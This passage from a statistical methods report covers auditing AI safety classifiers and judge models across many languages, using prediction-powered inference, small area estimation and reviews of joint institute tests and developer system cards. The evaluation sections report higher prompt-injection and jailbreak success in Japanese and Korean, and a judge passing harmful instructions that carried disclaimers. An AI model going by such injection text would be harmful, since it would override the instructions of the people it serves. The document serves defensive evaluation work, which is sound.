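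As a rule of thumb, Merad and colleagues suggest using intervals based on the normal distribution when there are at least 50 labels per language or other stratum, and a bootstrap method when there are fewer. But a bootstrap only resamples existing labels, so if all 20 labels agree with the judge, every resample will too. The number of disagreements therefore matters as much as the number of labels, and even 50 labels would contain only about four disagreements here.

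Power tuning adds another problem if the auditor estimates λ from the same labels. λ then overfits those labels, so the remaining errors look smaller than they are. In experiments by Emmenegger and colleagues, tuning λ this way gave poor coverage in small samples, and fixing λ at 1 improved coverage. With a poor judge, however, λ = 1 can make the estimate less precise than one based on the human labels alone.

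The auditor could instead take λ from other languages. The estimate stays unbiased for any λ chosen without the target language's labels, so borrowing λ is much safer than borrowing error rates. In the example, the best λ is 0.60 in the target language and 0.66 in English. Using the English value leaves the standard error at 3.6 points. For the weakest judge in the table above, the English value would raise the standard error from 4.2 to 4.7 points.

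Gao and colleagues propose a permutation test for comparing two models on the same prompts. The test doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it does assume that the differences between the models' human scores and between their judge scores are jointly symmetric around their averages. With yes-or-no labels, this assumption fails if the models are equally safe but the judge labels one unsafe more often. An auditor would therefore need to check that the judge applies the same standard to both models.

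### Treating each language as a stratum

A single correction for all languages can be right on average but wrong for every language. Suppose a judge understates the unsafe rate by 5 points in one language and overstates it by 5 points in another. With equal samples, the pooled correction is zero, so both estimates are still off by 5 points.

Stratified prediction-powered inference corrects each group separately, with its own λ, and weights the results by group size:

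estimate = Σ (N_h / N) [ ȳ_h + λ_h ( f̄_h,all − f̄_h,labelled ) ].

If the strata are languages, each bracketed term is the estimate for one language. The judge can be accurate in one language and useless in another without biasing either estimate. But each correction uses only the labels from its own language, so stratifying doesn't help a language with too few labels.

With one stratum per language, the rule of 50 labels per stratum would use the whole budget of 10,000 labels for 200 languages. Splitting each language into three score bands would leave about 17 labels per band. The safety audit by Merad and colleagues used 100 labels across five domains, an average of 20 per domain, and the intervals still had about the right coverage. However, the normal approximation would work less well if harm were rarer than in that audit.

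### Learning the judge's scale on other tasks

Emmenegger and colleagues developed a method that uses labels from other groups without relying on them for the correction. It estimates a separate average for each of many related tasks. For each target task, it uses the labels from all the other tasks to learn how human labels depend on the judge's scores. It then replaces each of the target task's scores with the human label predicted from that relationship, and uses the target task's own labels to correct the average error of these predictions. If the tasks are unlike each other, the predictions are poor and the interval widens, but the estimate remains unbiased if λ is fixed in advance.

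Shifting or rescaling the judge's scores would not improve the estimate. Adding the same amount to every score changes f̄_all and f̄_labelled equally, so their difference stays the same. Doubling every score halves the best λ, which cancels the change. The variance after power tuning depends only on the correlation, and neither change affects the correlation's size. Emmenegger and colleagues therefore conclude that the method can improve on power tuning only if the average human label is a nonlinear function of the judge's score. The best possible recalibration replaces ρ² in the variance formula with R², the share of variation in the human labels that the average label at each score explains.

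Suppose a judge can call a response safe, controversial or unsafe, which the auditor codes as 0, 1 and 2.

| Judge's label | Share of responses | Share that speakers call unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe (0) | 50% | 1% |
| Controversial (1) | 40% | 1% |
| Unsafe (2) | 10% | 91% |

Power tuning treats "controversial" as halfway between safe and unsafe. This gives ρ² = 0.40, so 50 labels give about as much precision as 83 would without the judge. If labels from other languages show that speakers almost never consider controversial responses unsafe, the auditor can recode safe and controversial as 0 and unsafe as 1. R² is then 0.81, and the same 50 labels give as much precision as 263. Recoding can't produce this gain with a judge that outputs only yes or no, because a straight line always fits two points.

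The main study tested whether GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro answered questions about the 2024 US presidential election differently when users stated their race or party. Each of the 72 tasks compared one model's answers to 186 questions under two versions of the prompt, such as one with the introduction "I am a Democrat" and one with no introduction. In each task, five people rated each of 40 pairs of answers for similarity in meaning, for a total of 14,400 ratings from 5,760 participants. GPT-5-mini, the automatic judge, rated every pair.

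The cross-task method gave narrower intervals than ordinary prediction-powered inference, especially when each task had few labels. A variant that also learned from the target task's own labels caught up as those labels increased. The narrower intervals may not be more accurate, because nobody had rated all 186 pairs in any task, and without those ratings there was no way to check how often the intervals contained the true average.

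To check errors and coverage, Emmenegger and colleagues ran a second experiment that treated GPT-5-mini's ratings as the truth and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The cross-task method had the lowest error, but in simulations with very different tasks it did worse than the variant that also used local labels. The election tasks shared the same questions and rating form, so they were probably more alike than languages would be. Speakers of two languages may disagree about what a controversial response is, and a judge may use its scale differently in each language.

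This approach differs from shrinkage, which pulls the estimates themselves towards each other and can make an individual language's interval unreliable.

### Where the savings come from

An auditor can also use the judge's labels to choose which responses people should label, as the earlier designs did with score bands. This sampling and the correction reduce the number of human labels needed in almost the same way, so using both adds little. In the running example, the judge flags 7.7% of responses, and 65% of those are unsafe, compared with about 5% of the rest. The table shows the variance of several designs with the same number of human labels.

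| How the auditor uses the judge's labels | Variance, relative to human labels alone |
|---|---|
| Correct the estimate | 72% |
| Sample flagged and unflagged responses in proportion to their numbers | 72% |
| Do both | 72% |
| Give flagged responses about twice their proportional share (Neyman allocation) | 67% |

If responses are already grouped by the judge's label, using that label again to correct the estimate within each group adds nothing. Every response in a group has the same label, so the judge's flag rate in the human-labelled sample always matches its rate in the whole group, and there is no difference to correct for.

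Liu and colleagues found nearly the same overlap with graded scores on real human judgements. They labelled a quarter of the items in eight comparisons on preference data and used the judge's scores to divide the items into bands. They measured how much a correction changed the squared error compared with the plain human average from the same bands. The table gives the range over the eight comparisons.

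| Bands per group | One linear correction per group | A separate correction in each band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% to 38.4% lower | 5.4% to 38.2% lower |
| 5 | 0% to 2.1% lower | 0% to 2.2% higher |
| 10 | 0.8% lower to 0.5% higher | 2.7% to 8.6% higher |

Correction helped substantially only when the sampling had not already used the scores. With ten bands, even the best possible linear correction, calculated from all the human labels, would have reduced the error by only 1.0% to 3.5%. An auditor has to estimate the correction from the sample, and when each band had its own correction, the estimation error outweighed the gain. Liu and colleagues also tried nonlinear corrections, which gave almost no further improvement with ten bands.

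An auditor who has not yet collected labels can therefore use the judge to form a few bands and skip the correction. In one of the datasets, with 100 labels, five bands gave a lower error than ten, which left 30 of the 40 strata with only two labels each. If people have already labelled a simple random sample, correcting the estimate gives most of the same benefit.

The remaining gain comes from Neyman allocation, which can make estimates worse when the judge is overconfident. More accurate estimates also don't always produce a more reliable ranking. Score-based allocation reduced the error for most of the question-answering systems that Liu and colleagues tested, but with 250 labels per system, it identified the best system in 97.2% of runs, compared with 99.1% for proportional allocation.

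In the running example, 50 labels with Neyman allocation give about the same precision as 75 without it. The margin of error on a 10% unsafe rate is still about 7 percentage points.

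## Small area estimation across languages

With 50 labels in a language, even good sampling and a judge model leave a margin of error of several points. The auditor can narrow it without more labels by using results from other languages. Small area estimation moves each language's estimate towards the value that a regression across languages predicts for it. This adjustment, called shrinkage, reduces the error on average but can increase it for a language whose true accuracy is far from the prediction.

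### From counties to languages

A national survey may reach too few people in each town for a useful local estimate. In 1979, Robert Fay and Roger Herriot of the US Census Bureau published a way to estimate income in small places by combining each place's sample with a regression prediction. In 1988, George Battese and colleagues used farmers' reports and satellite images to estimate how much corn and soybean Iowa counties grew. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (Yavuz and Kaplan, 2026) traces the two main kinds of small area model to these papers. Fay and Herriot's kind needs only one estimate per area, while Battese's uses individual records. The US government now relies on small area estimates of poverty to divide school funding among more than 13,000 districts, according to *Assumption-Lean Shrinkage and Model Averaging for Spatial Parameters* (2026).

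In an audit, each language is a small area. The direct estimate uses only that language's labels. The synthetic estimate comes from a regression on features that the auditor knows for every language, such as its family, its script and the amount of text on the web. The direct estimate is unbiased but noisy. The synthetic estimate is more stable, but it is wrong for any language that departs from the general pattern. Fay and Herriot's method takes a weighted average:

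estimate = w × direct + (1 − w) × synthetic, where w = A / (A + σ²).

Here σ² is the sampling variance of the direct estimate, and A is the variance of the languages' true values around the regression. A language with fewer labels has a larger σ², so its estimate relies more on the regression.

### Weighing 50 labels against a regression

Suppose a classifier catches 40 of 50 harmful messages in a language where the regression predicts 90% recall. True recall varies around the regression's predictions with a standard deviation of 5 points, so A is 0.05², or 0.0025. The direct estimate of 80% has a sampling variance of 0.8 × 0.2 / 50, or 0.0032. Its weight is therefore 0.0025 / 0.0057, or 0.44.

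| | 40 of 50 caught | 400 of 500 caught |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate (standard error) | 80% (5.7 points) | 80% (1.8 points) |
| Synthetic estimate | 90% | 90% |
| Weight on the direct estimate | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Combined estimate (standard error) | 85.6% (3.7 points) | 81.1% (1.7 points) |

The standard error of the combined estimate is √(w σ²). With 50 labels, the regression adds as much precision as another 64 labels would, but with 500 labels it improves the precision very little.

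These figures depend on A. If true recall had a standard deviation of 10 points around the regression instead of 5, the combined estimate would be 82.4%. If the standard deviation were 2 points, the estimate would be 88.9%. The auditor has to estimate A from the gaps between the direct estimates and the regression, which reflect both real differences and sampling error. Suppose the squared gap averages 57 and the sampling variance averages 32, both in squared percentage points. Then A is 57 − 32 = 25, which gives the standard deviation of 5 points.

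With few languages, this subtraction is unreliable and can give a negative number. When it does, the usual rule sets A to zero, which puts all the weight on the regression. An audit of ten languages could therefore treat real differences between them as noise.

### Tests on language models

In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad test of this method on language models. They used an empirical Bayes version, which estimates A from the data as above. They split each of more than a dozen datasets into subgroups, such as topics, and estimated the accuracy of four small open models in each subgroup from a sample of the questions. They repeated the sampling 1,000 times and compared the estimates with accuracy on the full dataset.

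On multiple-choice questions, the combined estimates had a mean squared error about 30% lower than the direct estimates and 20% lower than the synthetic ones. An auditor would need about 43% more labels to lower the direct estimates' error by 30%. The combined estimates' 95% intervals were on average 20% narrower than the direct ones. In most cases, they contained the true value more than 90% of the time, slightly below the intended 95%.

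On text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, where most subgroups were large, the combined estimates had 60% more squared error than the direct ones. The regression's most useful inputs were the model's identity and confidence, so its predictions for one model hardly varied between tasks. A regression like this would pull the estimate for every language towards the classifier's overall average.

Earlier the same year, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, tested a related method on hospital and speech recognition data. Only six of the 5,000 patients in their hospital sample were Hispanic women over 80. Their regression has terms for age, sex and ethnicity, plus a separate term for every combination. A penalty shrinks the terms that the data do not support. Without it, the regression would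 reproduce the direct estimates. The penalized regression was considerably more accurate than the direct estimates, especially for small groups, and could also outperform empirical Bayes. An auditor could include terms for language family and script in the same way, plus a separate term for each language.

An auditor can also shrink estimates that include a judge model's labels. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (2025) first makes a power-tuned estimate for each group, then pulls it towards the average of the machine predictions in that group. In an audit, that average would be the judge's flag rate in the language, which is a poor target if the judge misses harm mainly in low-resource languages.

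In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) instead pull the power-tuned estimates towards a regression. They estimated the accuracy of one model, phi-4, on 34 types of task, with about 27 graded questions per type. They predicted whether phi-4 would answer correctly using the answers of a mathematics model and a small general model, and the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

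| Method | Mathematics model | General model | Earlier models' success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, human or automatic grades only | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Direct, power-tuned | 8.0 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Fay–Herriot on the grades | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Fay–Herriot on the power-tuned estimates | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| Same, with task types grouped by benchmark | 7.2 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

The best result was 5.9 points, and roughly matching it without a model would take nearly twice as many grades. All the methods' 95% intervals had coverage of 93% to 95%.

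Most of the improvement came from the regression's features, since pulling every task type towards one common average barely reduced the error. The mathematics model and the general model predicted individual answers about equally well, but the general model was much better at predicting which task types were hard. An auditor therefore cannot tell from a judge's accuracy on single messages how well its flag rates would predict differences between languages.

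### Modelling counts by family and script

The simple formula breaks down when a classifier catches 50 of 50 messages. The estimated sampling variance is then zero, so the direct estimate gets all the weight and the auditor reports a recall of 100% with no uncertainty. A hierarchical Bayesian model avoids this by working with the counts themselves:

caught ~ Binomial(n, p)

logit(p) = b₀ + family effect + script effect + b₁ × log(training text) + language effect.

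The logit is the logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p), and modeling it keeps p between 0% and 100%. The model treats the family effects as draws from one normal distribution and the language effects as draws from another, and estimates the spread of each. Languages in the same family share a family effect, so a language's estimate depends more on data from related languages than on data from unrelated ones.

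In an invented example, b₀ is 2.2, which corresponds to a recall of 90%. A family effect of −0.4 and an effect of −0.5 from scarce training text lower the total to 1.3, a recall of 79%. A language effect of −0.3 lowers it further to 1.0, a recall of 73%. When a language has few labels, the model keeps its language effect close to zero unless the counts are strong evidence of a larger one.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a simpler version for counts of correct answers. It gives all the subdomains of a domain a shared beta distribution, which acts like a set of extra labels. A recall of 90% that varies by 5 points between languages is equivalent to 35 extra messages, of which the classifier caught 31.5. If the classifier caught 40 of 50 labeled messages in a language, its estimated recall is then 71.5 / 85, or 84.1%.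 If it caught all 50, the estimate is 95.9%. The 84.1% is lower than the earlier 85.6% because the earlier formula calculated the sampling variance from the observed 80%, which exaggerated the noise.

An auditor can use simulation to plan how many labels such a model needs. Dutey-Magni (2018), in *Bayesian Sample Size Determination for Planning Hierarchical Bayes Small Area Estimates*, draws plausible true rates, simulates samples of a given size, fits the model and counts how many areas miss a precision target, then searches for the smallest adequate sample size. The target follows a convention in official statistics of withholding an estimate whose standard error exceeds 20% of its value. Under this convention, a classifier's recall can be publishable when its miss rate, estimated from the same labels, is not. In the worked case, the standard error of 3.7 points is 4% of the 85.6% recall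 but 26% of the 14.4% miss rate.

In *DEPART* (2026), Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model to seven language models' scores on 15 benchmarks in 63 languages. Languages typically differed by 8 to 9 points after adjusting for the model and benchmark. Resource class, language family, script and distance from English together explained 79% of the variance between languages on knowledge and comprehension tasks, and 92% on reasoning tasks. The 90% intervals were wide, at 57% to 93% and 73% to 99% respectively.

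### When related languages behave differently

The features in *DEPART* explained how hard a language is for models in general, but in particular languages individual models still did about 5 points better or worse than the features predicted. An auditor usually wants the error rate of one classifier, so this variation counts towards A. The 5-point scatter in the worked case is therefore plausible, at least for tests of knowledge and reasoning.

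Language family can be a misleading predictor when developers treat related languages differently. Suppose a company trains a classifier on Hindi safety data but not on Bhojpuri, which belongs to the same family and uses the same script. A small area model that uses family would pull the accuracy estimate for Bhojpuri towards the higher one for Hindi. Adding the amount of safety training data in each language as a feature would help, but an outside auditor rarely knows that amount.

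Yavuz and Kaplan tested cases where areas differ in more than their overall level. The standard model assumes that a feature has the same effect everywhere. In an audit, this could mean assuming that mixing in English words lowers recall equally in every language. Their adaptive model lets each effect vary between areas and estimates by how much. It draws heavily on data from other areas for effects that are similar everywhere, and relies more on local data for effects that vary.

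They simulated mathematics scores for small ethnic groups of students in US states. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 40 points.

| | Standard model | Adaptive model |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 95% intervals, similar states | 72% | 93% |
| Coverage of 95% intervals, dissimilar states | 50% | 93% |
| Typical error in dissimilar states, groups of up to 3 students | 9.9 points | 28.1 points |
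| Typical error in dissimilar states, groups of 11 to 30 | 9.5 points | 9.9 points |
| Typical error in dissimilar states, groups of more than 30 | 7.1 points | 6.4 points |

Yavuz and Kaplan found that the standard model's intervals contained the true average for Asian students in Alaska only 2% of the time, while the adaptive model's did 95% of the time. The adaptive model's better coverage comes with very large errors in the smallest groups. The standard model looks better in those groups than it should, because the simulation placed their true averages close to the overall average. An auditor with two or three harmful messages in a language would get a reliable interval from the adaptive model, but it would be too wide to be useful.

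### Languages with no labels

When a language has no labels, the estimate comes from the regression alone. In the invented example above, the regression predicted a logit of 1.3, or 79%. If language effects have a standard deviation of 0.5, the 95% range for a new language of that family runs from 58% to 91%. Uncertainty about the other terms would widen this range.

The most careful recent test of such predictions is *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026). Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues had native speakers translate and adapt 100 templates for school mathematics problems, so that the same problems existed in 15 languages. They fitted a hierarchical logistic regression to the answers of open models, with model size, reasoning, the number of web pages in each language and its grammatical distance from English as predictors. Then they withheld each language in turn and predicted its scores.

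| Average prediction error | No data from the language | With 10 templates in the language |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of all models | 3.2 points | 2.4 points |
| Score of one particular model | 6.0 points | 4.2 points |

Without any data from the language, the errors were 63% and 39% lower than those from using averages. The language features explained 92% of the variation between languages in general, but only 23% of the variation in how particular models did in particular languages. Apertus-70B, for example, scored 23% in English, although its size and the language's features predicted 75%. An auditor could use such a regression to guess which languages are hard for most classifiers, but it would often miss the language in which a particular classifier fails.

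Ten templates reduced the error for one model by almost a third, so even a few labels are valuable. But a template can generate many questions with known answers, while a speaker has to judge every harmful message separately.

Older attempts gave mixed results. In *Predicting Performance for Natural Language Processing Tasks* (2020), Xia, Anastasopoulos and colleagues predicted scores on nine tasks from features of the languages and training data. For translations of TED talks, their typical error was 6.0 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, compared with 7.3 points for ten translation researchers given the same information. The predictor was less reliable when extrapolating. Its predictions of how scores would change with the amount of training data were off by 1.8 points for Turkish and 10.0 for Portuguese.

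In *Predicting the Performance of Multilingual NLP Models*, Srinivasan, Sitaram and colleagues (2021) tested new languages directly. They fine-tuned two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, on one language at a time and predicted how well each fine-tuned model would perform in other languages. The table gives the average prediction error in percentage points.

| Model and task | Predictor, other scores in the language known | Predictor, language withheld | Average of the other languages |
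|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, sentence inference | 0.8 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| mBERT, parts of speech | 6.4 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| mBERT, names | 9.4 | 15.5 | 13.7 |
| XLM-R, sentence inference | 0.5 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| XLM-R, parts of speech | 8.3 | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| XLM-R, names | 8.6 | 12.9 | 12.5 |

For a withheld language, the predictor did worse than a plain average in three of the six rows. In a larger experiment with XLM-R, however, it correctly identified which of two languages would score higher more than 95% of the time, even when one of them was new. The item response model of refusal described earlier also ranked responses well in withheld languages. Such rankings can help an auditor decide what to label next, but they don't provide error rates.

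### From mathematics to safety

Enevoldsen and colleagues chose mathematics because the right answer is the same in every language, and they warn that the patterns may differ in other fields. The right label for a message can depend on local law, taboos and who labels it. Differences between annotators or translators may then appear in a regression as differences between languages.

The relationship with resources may also differ in shape. Models do better at mathematics in languages with more text, but the earlier experiments showed that refusal follows resources less regularly. As a weak model's Yoruba improves, its unsafe rate may first rise, because it understands more of the requests, and then fall once safety training takes effect. A regression that treats the effect of training text as a single straight line would miss both changes.

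Developers' choices probably also matter more for safety. After a scandal or a new law, a company can add refusal training or classifier data for one language, while the language's measurable features stay the same. This would increase the model-specific variation that those features already failed to explain in mathematics. No study described here has tested how well language features predict a safety classifier's recall on real traffic in a withheld language.

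Small area estimation also cannot correct for an unrepresentative sample. If every direct estimate comes from translated prompts that are too easy, the combined estimates of accuracy will be too high as well.

### How shrinkage can hide a failing language

Audits are largely meant to find languages in which the safeguards fail, but shrinkage pulls the estimates for those languages towards the rest. Suppose the regression predicts 90% recall, but the classifier's true recall in one language is 75%. With 50 harmful messages, the direct estimate averages 75% and gets a weight of 0.4, so the combined estimate averages 84%. An auditor who requires 80% recall would usually pass the classifier in this language.

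The interval does not show the problem either. It extends 7.6 points each way, and with the weight fixed at 0.4 it would contain the true recall of 75% only about 28% of the time, compared with about 99% for a language whose true recall is the predicted 90%. Coverage can therefore average 95% over languages and still be very low in the languages that matter most.

Direct estimates mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose the classifier has a true recall of 90% in all 200 languages and the auditor checks 50 harmful messages in each. By chance alone, about five languages will score 80% or lower, and the lowest will typically score about 78%. An auditor who investigates the lowest direct scores may spend much of the budget on languages that scored low only by chance. Researchers face the same problem with small groups of patients in drug trials, and *Unified implementation and comparison of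 Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) notes that regulatory guidance also proposes shrinkage for those groups.

Withholding estimates from small samples can leave some groups out of the results. The US national school assessment does not publish an average for groups of fewer than 62 students. In some years this rule has left American Indian and Alaska Native students without a published score in more than 40 states.

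The simplest safeguard is to publish both the direct and the combined estimates. In the example, the direct estimate is 75% (63% to 87%) and the combined one is 84% (76% to 92%). Readers can then see that data from other languages raised the estimate by 9 points.

The auditor can also test whether a language fits the regression. If the model is right, the gap between the direct estimate and the regression should have a standard deviation of √(A + σ²), which is 7.9 points here. The 15-point gap is 1.9 standard deviations, and about 12 of 200 languages would have a gap that large by chance, so the test cannot reliably detect moderate failures like this one. If the classifier catches only 30 of 50 messages in a language, the gap is 3.5 standard deviations, which should happen in about one language in 2,000. The auditor should then report the direct estimate for that language and collect more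 labels. Herlihy and colleagues use similar tests of fit to find which characteristics explain the differences between groups.

Limiting the shrinkage protects unusual languages automatically. One rule allows the combined estimate to move at most one direct standard error.

| Caught | Direct estimate | Full shrinkage | Limited shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| 30 of 50 | 60% | 79.7% | 66.9% |

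The limit leaves the original case unchanged but keeps the second language well below the others. *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation* (2026) describes a smoother alternative, a prior that strongly shrinks the estimates for most areas but leaves the few that truly differ almost unchanged. With 50 labels, though, no rule can reliably distinguish a true recall of 75% from a true recall of 85% with an unlucky sample.

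Finally, the auditor can check the whole method on languages where the answer is known. To do this, the auditor can pick perhaps ten languages at random, label 500 harmful messages in each, and fit the model with only 50 from each language. The combined estimates should then be closer than the direct estimates to the results from all 500 messages. Ten languages give only a rough check of the intervals, because even if the true coverage were 70%, at least nine of the ten intervals would contain the right value 15% of the time. To test predictions for unlabelled languages, the auditor has to withhold all 500 of a language's labels when fitting the model, and the ten should include languages with as little text as those the regression will be used for.

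Cross-validation is cheaper because it reuses the existing labels. Kawano and colleagues split each group's labels into five parts, fitted the model without one part and compared its estimates with that part. The plain comparison overstated the chosen method's error fourfold because the withheld labels were noisy too. Correcting for that noise reduced the overstatement to 7% on average. However, their groups had about 108 labels each. The score also averaged the error over all groups, so a good score would not rule out a large error in one language.

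## What official tests, developers and platforms report

Outside auditors often lack both the labels and the traffic data that these methods need, so they have to rely on what others publish. Government institutes have jointly tested two models in ten languages. AI developers publish safety results with their major models. EU law requires very large online platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is in each official EU language.

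### The joint test in ten languages

In early 2025, AI safety institutes and other public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. The testers translated English prompts from three benchmarks, by hand or by machine with checks by native speakers, producing over 6,000 new prompts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the results without saying which model produced which.

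| Category | Prompts in the full set |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaking by prompt injection | 251 |
| Privacy | 148 |
| Intellectual property | 100 |
| Violent crime | 100 |
| Non-violent crime | 100 |
| Total | 699 |

Some languages had only part of the set. Farsi had 248 prompts and Cantonese had 148. Neither included prompt injections, which add text meant to override earlier instructions, for example to make the model reveal a password.

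A judge model and human annotators both decided whether each response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Where they disagreed, the human label counted. On average, 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. In every language, the rate was above 80% for the first model and above 60% for the second. Both models' rates in other languages were within about 10 to 15 points of their English rates.

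The institutes' chapters on individual languages give more detailed figures. The order of the two models may differ between rows.

| Language and prompts | Acceptable responses, two models |
|---|---|
| French, all except injection | Above 90% for both |
| Farsi, 248 prompts | About 95% for both combined |
| Japanese, crime, privacy and intellectual property | 80% and 93% |
| Japanese, injection | 36% and 67% |
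| Mandarin, injection | 65% and 67% |
| English, injection | 74% and 77% |

Farsi looks safer than Japanese partly because nobody tested Farsi on injection, the category with the weakest safeguards. The averages also hide a large failure in Japanese, where one model resisted 36% of injection attempts, compared with 74% in English. With 251 prompts in each language, the margin of error on that difference is about 8 points. Korean showed a similar weakness. Injection succeeded in Korean but not English 98 times, and in English but not Korean 29 times. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 22.

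Smaller differences are much less certain. The Kiswahili test on violent crime had 100 prompts. If 85% of a model's responses to them were acceptable, the margin of error would be 7 points for that rate and about 10 points for the difference from English. For the overall rate across all 699 prompts, the margin would be 2.6 points. Labelling errors add to this uncertainty, and the published results use a single run per language.

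English had lower rates on privacy than some other languages, which surprised the institutes. The English rate was about 8 points below that of the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other. With 148 prompts, the difference between two given languages has a margin of error of 8 to 10 points, and comparing English with whichever other language did best makes a large gap more likely by chance. In one part of the privacy test, a model's rate was 91.7% in Japanese and 89.6% in English, a difference of one response out of 48.

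### A judge that missed half the unacceptable responses

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes published the first findings in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The judge's results looked fairly similar across languages until native speakers reviewed the responses. The network gave Telugu and Farsi as examples of languages where the reviews differed from the judge's results. In the full results, the difference was largest for Japanese.

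| Language | Judge and annotators disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |

These disagreement rates don't track how well-resourced the languages are, since Kiswahili, a low-resource language, is among those with the lowest rates. The rates may partly reflect differences in annotation. One person labelled all the Telugu responses and one labelled all the Farsi ones, while Korea's four reviewers often disagreed with each other. The rates also may not cover the same decisions in every language. The French annotators agreed with the judge on acceptability 97% of the time, which would imply 3% disagreement, but the table gives 8.3%.

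The Japanese chapter gives the full counts for 400 prompts, which makes it possible to calculate the judge's recall.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to annotators | 81 (20%) | 30 (8%) |
| Unacceptable according to the judge | 41 (10%) | 11 (3%) |
| Agreement on acceptability | 90% | 95% |
| Judge's recall | 51% | 37% |
| Refusals according to annotators | 152 | 224 |
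| Refusals that the judge also found | 67 | 150 |

The second model is a real example of the problem described earlier, in which a judge misses most of the unsafe responses despite 95% agreement. The judge often accepted responses that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In Telugu, it accepted step-by-step instructions for an unauthorised deepfake advertising campaign because they ended with a short section on ethics.

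Japan's institute considers the judge promising for screening because it never rejected a response that the annotators accepted. But the judge passed half or more of the unacceptable responses, so it is of little use for finding them. The annotators could see the judge's labels while they worked, which may have increased their agreement with it.

A judge recognised refusals almost perfectly in the audit of English, Chinese and Spanish responses described earlier, but it missed more than half of Model 1's refusals in Japanese. In Farsi, it recognised refusals only when they came at the start of the response. Farsi responses often gave an explanation before the refusal, possibly because a blunt refusal can seem impolite.

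### Telugu questions, English answers

The two models often replied in a different language from the prompt. One answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. One model replied to Cantonese prompts entirely in English half the time and entirely in Mandarin 42% of the time. The published rates therefore measure how safely the models respond to prompts in a language, but only partly measure how safely they write in that language.

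Many Telugu responses counted as harmless because they had nothing to do with the question. The institutes added a "not applicable" label during the exercise to handle such cases better. An auditor should report how many responses were irrelevant as a separate figure, for the same reason that comprehension rates should be reported separately.

The Cantonese test also mixed two legal settings. Its prompts used Hong Kong Cantonese, but the annotator judged the responses by the laws and norms that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt tested whether the models would violate the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had already expired in Canada.

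The network changed its methods for its next joint test, which covered AI agents. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the participants used two judge models, recorded more about the quality of each output, and translated the judges' instructions into the language of the task.

### What a developer's safety scores measure

Developers have far more data than the institutes, but their published scores often measure something other than what an auditor wants to measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, presents results on "Production Benchmarks", conversations representative of difficult examples from real use. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

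This choice of test items also affects comparisons between models. Suppose an old and a new model each give an unsafe answer to any prompt 10% of the time, at random. If the developer keeps only the prompts on which the old model failed, and reuses its recorded answers, the old model scores 0% for safety and the new one 90%, although they are equally safe. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem in its tests with fixed jailbreak prompts, where it expected the older models to do worse because attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. To check that robustness generalises, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker model that had not contributed to the new model's training data.

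The fixed jailbreak tests cover biological, violence and cybersecurity risks. Their results have 95% intervals, an improvement on most of the classifier benchmarks described earlier. But an interval for each type of risk gives no information about Hausa or Tajik unless the developer also separates the results by language.

In the Astra report, OpenAI describes the Production Benchmarks without giving their mix of languages. In the system card for GPT-5, an older model, OpenAI stated that its benchmarks covered multiple languages and that language models graded the answers. An auditor cannot tell from such a statement how many prompts were in each language or whether anyone had checked the graders in those languages.

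For another older model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used the observed distribution of an earlier model's conversations to estimate what share of all outputs would violate each policy. This comes closer to accuracy on real traffic, but an average over all traffic barely reflects languages with little traffic. Suppose 0.05% of all outputs violate a policy, and one language accounts for 0.1% of traffic and has a violation rate of 5%. That rate is 100 times the average, yet eliminating those violations would raise the share of all outputs that comply only from 99.950% to 99.955%.

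General language ability is not a good substitute for a safety test either. In October 2025, OpenAI tested its open safety classifiers, gpt-oss-safeguard, on general knowledge questions that professionals had translated into 14 languages. The classifiers did as well as the models they were built from, but OpenAI notes that this does not directly assess how well they classify content under a policy. In the UbuntuGuard test described earlier, the larger classifier did far worse in African languages than in English.

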